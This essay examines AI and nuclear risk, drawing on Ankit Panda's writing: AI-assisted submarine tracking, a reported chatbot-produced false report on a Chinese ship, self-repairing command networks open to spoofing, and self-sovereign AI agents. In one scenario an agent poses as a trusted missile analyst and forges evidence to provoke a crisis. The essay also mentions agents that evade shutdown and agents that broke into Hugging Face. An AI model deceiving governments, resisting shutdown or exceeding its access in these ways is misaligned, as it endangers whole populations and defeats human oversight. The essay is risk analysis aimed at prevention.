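The two sides disagree mainly about whether the defender would have time to react. AI can speed up design much more easily than it can speed up launching satellites, laying sensors across an ocean or testing interceptors against realistic decoys. A rival would see some of this work and could respond with cheap countermeasures before it was finished. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument when the rival is a large nuclear power with strong AI of its own. Acton and Panda call China America's closest competitor in AI, so the wide gap that Pimpale imagines currently fits the United States and North Korea better than the United States and China. That may be why Panda's North Korean example is so worrying.

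The evidence is too thin to place Panda firmly on either side. The sentence in the Carnegie paper takes the threat to submarines seriously but gives no date or probability, and allows that the threat may be only apparent. Acton and Panda also decline to settle the older argument over whether counterforce could meaningfully limit the damage from a nuclear war. Panda's policy advice is clearer, and Bell finds it broadly in line with the view that nuclear rivals are safer when each accepts its own vulnerability. Someone could hold that view whether or not they believe AI will find submarines.

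### How doubt could drive the United States and China

Fear of a successful first strike can change policy even if such a strike is impossible. Suppose a Chinese planner wants 20 missiles to survive an attack. If the attacker would destroy 95% of the force, China needs 400 missiles. If AI raises that to 99%, it needs 2,000. The planner may not know which figure is right, and building too few missiles would be much worse than building too many.

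China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly, for reasons that outsiders dispute. Acton and Panda cite American estimates that its stockpile grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2019 to the low 600s in 2024, and will pass 1,000 by 2030. They argue that Washington would feel obliged to respond because American planners generally assume that they need two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. At that rate, 300 new Chinese silos would call for 600 warheads, a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys. Russia and China would answer an American buildup with more weapons of their own, and Acton and Panda expect that the resulting race would leave the United States without the advantage it wanted. Panda nevertheless thought it unlikely, in *Interview – Ankit Panda* (2025), that Washington would decide against expanding its arsenal. He wrote about American strategy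 again in September 2026 in *Logics of Arming*, a newsletter post of eleven propositions.

China could adopt launch on warning more quickly and cheaply than it could build hundreds of new missiles. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward this policy. Under it, an enemy's ability to find China's launchers would matter much less, but a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983 would be much more dangerous.

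American officials also worry about China's use of AI to track their forces. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, examined thousands of Chinese military tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found a strong interest in using AI to combine data from many sensors. In spring 2026 a Chinese company, Jing'an, claimed to have used ship and flight data to follow more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials doubted Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications but still found the rise of such companies worrying. Following surface ships and aircraft is much easier than finding a submerged submarine, but claims like these could make American planners nervous about their submarines well before anyone can track one.

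A conventional war could make the same fears acute. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that China is fielding regional missile systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. One is the DF-26, which can reach the American base on Guam. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), China has integrated AI into the missile for guidance and maneuver. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect ships and bases. They might also attack the radars and command posts that support the launchers.

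If China's nuclear-capable launchers were being destroyed and its commanders were losing contact with their units, Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. AI would increase this risk if it let American forces destroy launchers faster than Chinese leaders could work out what was happening. It would not solve the underlying problem that satellite images seldom show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

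In *The New Nuclear Age*, Panda urges nuclear-armed states to avoid threatening each other's nuclear forces, and suggests that they could promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Bell fairly objects that the governments the book describes are eager for nuclear advantage and so would reject this advice. AI adds a practical difficulty, because satellites and software that track conventional missiles can also track nuclear ones. A promise of restraint would therefore have to cover how commanders use the information, which a rival can't easily check.

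### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report produced with AI circulated through the US military. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN that September. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

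One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war." Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

The story rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), in The Intercept, both rely on CNN's reporting, so neither confirms it independently. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Biddle's claim that the episode could have led to human extinction goes well beyond the evidence, since nothing in CNN's account, as Schuler relays it, suggests that either country readied its nuclear forces. A forced boarding could have caused a serious crisis, but a nuclear war would have required many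 further decisions.

If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot failed to identify an ambiguous object from scattered evidence, one of the jobs it would have in a counterforce campaign, and the familiar format made its answer look better supported than it was. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence can create this sort of false confidence among leaders who face nuclear decisions. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so it would not have applied to the ship. Panda does not appear to have commented on the episode. People caught the error late but could still recall the aircraft, which would be impossible with a ballistic missile after launch.

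## AI agents inside and outside nuclear command

In the case of the Chinese ship, officials stopped the operation because they could still examine the intelligence behind it. In autumn 2026, Panda wrote about AI agents whose work would be harder to check. A November memo covers agents that a government might install in its own NC3, and a September newsletter post covers agents outside any government's control that could push two nuclear powers into a crisis.

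### A command network that repairs itself

Nuclear planners have long assumed that a command system only gets worse once a nuclear war begins, an assumption Panda calls "almost axiomatic". Explosions destroy transmitters, jamming and cyberattacks cut links, and repair crews cannot keep up. Self-healing NC3 interests him mainly because it might reverse this decline during the war.

In the memo, which Panda wrote for a Washington workshop, agents assess the damage as a crisis develops, choose a new configuration for the network and put it into effect. An "overseer" agent might direct thousands of others, each monitoring or repairing part of the system. Panda compares the result to a brain that reorganizes itself after an injury.

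Parts of the system Panda describes already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) notes that businesses use teams of agents to support executives' decisions. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has worked on using AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Panda's system would go further, because its agents could change the network themselves.

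Even very good agents could not rebuild a transmitter. They could only find routes through surviving equipment, so a country would still need to build plenty of spare links before a war.

### One damaged link

Suppose a state sends orders to its submarines from a coastal station, using very-low-frequency radio that reaches a little way into seawater. During a conventional war, an explosion cuts the cable between headquarters and the station. Without AI agents, headquarters staff know only that they have lost contact with the station. The enemy may have cut the cable by accident or may be starting a campaign against nuclear command, and engineers could need hours to find out. Leaders who expect to lose touch with the submarines have a reason to authorize the captains to fire on their own, or to launch other missiles while they still can.

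With self-healing NC3, agents would check the station's power supply, nearby links and recent satellite images, and conclude that only the cable had failed. The overseer would send the orders to the station by satellite, or move the broadcast to an aircraft trailing a long antenna. Headquarters could transmit again within minutes, so the leaders could wait.

Panda's memo argues that leaders who were confident of keeping control would feel less pressure to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which would be stabilizing. Panda also suggests that working communications could help leaders negotiate an end to a war that had already escalated far.

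The argument works better for pre-delegation than for launch on warning. A government pre-delegates largely because it expects to lose contact with its forces, and the agents address that fear. Governments also adopt launch on warning because they fear losing missiles in their silos, and a better network would not protect those missiles. A country with well-hidden submarines and fragile radio links would therefore gain the most.

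Leaders would also need this confidence before a war, because governments choose these policies in peacetime. Exercises can show whether agents cope with the failures that engineers thought to include, but nobody can rehearse a real nuclear attack on the whole network, so leaders could be confident and wrong. A government that had given up pre-delegation and then lost its network would be worse off than one that had never trusted the agents.

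The enemy could instead attack the agents rather than the cable. False fault reports would lead the agents to treat a working cable as broken, and the overseer would move the submarine broadcast to a link that the enemy can jam. The screens at headquarters would show a healthy network throughout. The submarines couldn't correct the mistake, because they usually listen without replying to avoid giving away their positions.

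Panda argues that the agents could be destabilizing because they would create a layer that adversaries could attack and operators could not verify. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* similarly warns about AI in nuclear operations generally, citing flawed language models, manipulated data and new openings for cyberattack.

Verification gets harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose 2,000 agents each make one change, and each change has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a harmful mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful mistake is about 18%. The overseer might catch it, but if all the agents run on the same model, the overseer could share the flaw that caused it.

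A person could approve each change, but the network could then repair itself only as fast as that person could respond. A more cautious design would let agents diagnose faults freely but switch only between routes that engineers had already tested. The system would be far easier to trust, but it would lose much of the inventiveness that drew Panda to the idea.

A network agent could also affect command without being involved in a launch decision. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) separates command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks advanced AI could affect each in very different ways. Self-healing NC3 would make the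 two harder to separate. If the surviving links could carry orders to the submarines or the bombers but not both, an agent that chose the submarines would narrow the president's options.

### Why success could also be dangerous

Even agents that worked perfectly would create a problem, because the fear of losing control discourages leaders from ordering limited nuclear strikes. Panda points out that leaders who trusted their command system to repair itself might find the risk of such strikes more acceptable.

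Some officials already want limited options. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options" that have a chance of managing escalation favorably. Reliable communications would weaken one objection to such options. But it would still be uncertain how the enemy would respond and whether its leaders still controlled their own forces, so even a president with perfect command of American forces could set off an all-out war.

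Panda says it is not obvious whether the technology would help or harm stability overall. But he notes that the stabilizing argument assumes the network would endure, which is the point contested in the destabilizing argument. Until someone can show that the agents would survive a determined attack, the benefits are hypothetical, but a government that connects them takes on new vulnerabilities immediately. This supports Panda's judgment that building the system would be a bad idea and, "on net, a highly risky path".

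Panda is less sure that governments will agree, and he expects the idea to appeal to states that have struggled for decades to make NC3 robust. In *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (2026), he and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, discussed what happens when AI outpaces the cautious culture of nuclear organizations.

Panda identifies the near-term risk as a rival fielding untested agents. He wants Washington to discourage such deployments, promote a norm that states leave each other's command networks alone, and study which uses of agents carry the least risk.

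Discouraging a rival from using agents in nuclear command will be hard, because an outsider can't see what software runs inside a command network. The United States would also have little credibility if it were building something similar, and according to The War Zone, American officials already want AI to help orders get through. A norm against interfering with command systems is more promising because it would reduce the fear of losing control without adding any agents. But it would need clear boundaries, because if agents rerouted nuclear orders over civilian cables and satellites, a rival might not know which systems it had promised to leave alone.

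The study is the easiest recommendation to act on. Lin sees planning and predictive maintenance as useful nuclear applications of AI, and there would usually be time to correct an error in them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for AI-informed safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association asks for independent audits and regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations. Either process could include Panda's question about agents.

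### When the third party is an AI

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately brings about. The term also covers a crisis between them that the third party makes worse. In the older literature, the third party is usually a smaller nuclear power or an ally with something to gain. It may want only a crisis that brings a powerful patron to its aid. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa planned to reveal its few nuclear bombs to Western governments if it faced a serious threat, hoping they would step in.

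Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, cites two later extensions of the idea. Robert Ayson's 2010 article considered terrorists as the third party. James Johnson's 2021 article brought in AI, but Panda notes that this work still focused mainly on humans being in charge. Panda proposes that the third party, C, could itself be a self-sovereign AI or a group of them. Such an AI can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. He had not seen anyone else write about this possibility.

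The change matters for deterrence because a state that provokes a war between two others has territory and leaders that the victims can threaten, while an AI running on rented computers in several countries has neither. The victims could stop the AI only by cutting off its money and computing power. It would not need access to nuclear weapons. Panda distinguishes this problem from a loss of control inside a nuclear system, such as one caused by a badly built North Korean machine for automatic retaliation.

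In his most developed example, the AI poses as a pseudonymous online analyst of B's missile programs. Its work is good, journalists cite it, and A's intelligence services quietly follow it. During a crisis, it publishes invented but consistent evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's analysts give the report a lot of weight because the source has never been wrong. They conclude that A would have less warning of an attack, and A raises its readiness. B may then see these preparations and respond with its own, creating a real danger.

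An invented example shows why the record is so persuasive. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 5% chance that B has moved warheads. They believe the source would have an 80% chance of reporting a move if there was one and a 1% chance if there wasn't. After the report, they should put the chance of a move at about 81%. But a record of honest work is weak evidence against deliberate deception. If the analysts allowed a 10% chance that the source was an impostor waiting to make this claim, their estimate would be only about 28%, though that might still alarm a government in a crisis.

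Panda's other scenarios involve cyber operations, forged messages, paid intermediaries and the obligations of allies. They all depend on an AI that can keep itself running, has a reason to provoke a crisis, and can mislead a government.

### Could an AI pay its own way?

Panda takes the definition of self-sovereign AI from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays the agent's costs and can stop it by shutting it down or withdrawing its accounts. The 40 or so research agents that Panda runs from an old laptop are at this level. An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the third, it can start new copies faster than others can shut down the existing ones. At the fourth, it can also revise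 its own methods and code as conditions change.

The evidence is strongest for small, simple operations. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and another system that can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would barely break even, and only while websites kept paying for its posts. The best agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time on a test of complete freelance projects, but much stronger models have appeared since.

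Some agents already manage their own money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some survived market pressure and others did not. By November the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published *Sovereign Agents*, a report on the wider danger. Euronews's *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarized the worry as agents that "never stop".

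Producing years of convincing missile analysis would take much more than writing blog posts. If an agent rented a leading company's model, that company could also cut it off. An agent using a freely downloadable model would avoid that risk but would have to find its own computers. Panda allows that humans might help such agents, which makes the scenario much easier to believe. Human help would also make the scenario more like the old problem, because a government could find and punish the helpers.

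### Would it have a reason to provoke a crisis?

Panda says that reasonably well-aligned agents should not try to cause a nuclear war, but that an ordinary goal, such as obtaining more computing power or competing with other agents, could lead them to take dangerous actions. In one of his scenarios, A and B are competing to regulate AI, and their efforts threaten the computers that C relies on. A crisis between A and B could then benefit C.

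Panda changed his view of AI risk partly because of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. He took that summer's failures as evidence that agents can pursue their goals in surprising and harmful ways, but he leaves open whether such behavior counts as misalignment.

A capable AI agent that needed power stations, data centers and a working internet to survive would have a strong reason to prevent nuclear war, and Panda acknowledges that forged messages could calm a crisis as well as inflame it. The more plausible danger is that an agent seeks a limited crisis and misjudges how far it will escalate, as human governments have often done. But the agents' behavior in July fell far short of a deliberate plan to set two governments against each other, and it is only weak evidence that agents would form one.

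### Would governments believe it?

If CNN's sources were right, the false report about the Chinese ship supports both sides, since it nearly led to a boarding but a proper check showed it was false. In Panda's example, A could look for the warheads with its own satellites and would probably want more than an anonymous account before raising its readiness. Panda concedes that the scenario assumes A is not using equally capable agents, which might expose the fraud.

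The deception would be most likely to work against a government with few satellites and little time. India and Pakistan are an obvious concern. Perry World House notes that their conflict in May 2025 escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

Exposing the AI might not end the crisis either. Panda warns that frightened leaders in A might decide that B had been controlling it if they lacked firm proof of who was responsible. B would find this hard to disprove, especially if A had also begun to doubt whether messages from B were genuine. This is one of the most convincing parts of the post, because it requires only that an AI is caught interfering and that a government is already inclined to suspect its rival.

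Panda presents the idea tentatively. The post's subtitle is "Humor me for a second", and he accepts that the plausibility of each scenario depends on assumptions about alignment and infrastructure. He claims only that even one self-sovereign AI would create a new path to catalytic war that deserves theoretical attention.

### Shanahan's response

Shanahan spoke at an Arms Control Association event on 11 September, a week after Panda's post appeared, and *Arms Control Today* published the remarks in its November issue. Panda thanked Shanahan for mentioning the post. Shanahan's main message was that AI could do more harm by speeding up decisions, shaping what commanders believe and increasingly acting on people's behalf than by being given control of the weapons.

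The false analyst fits this description well, but Shanahan's warning is broader and applies even to an AI that does not pay its own bills. He is particularly worried about "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. Panda used the same phrase in December about the risk of relying on overconfident models in research.

Slovic and Lin (2026) make a related case about current systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They think these systems could help start a war by amplifying human blind spots and flooding leaders with information. Governments are already adopting the kinds of AI that Shanahan, Slovic and Lin describe, so their warnings are more urgent than Panda's. But the defenses overlap. Checking a striking report against independent evidence helps protect an analyst whether the report came from a self-sovereign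 AI, a foreign intelligence service or a colleague's chatbot.
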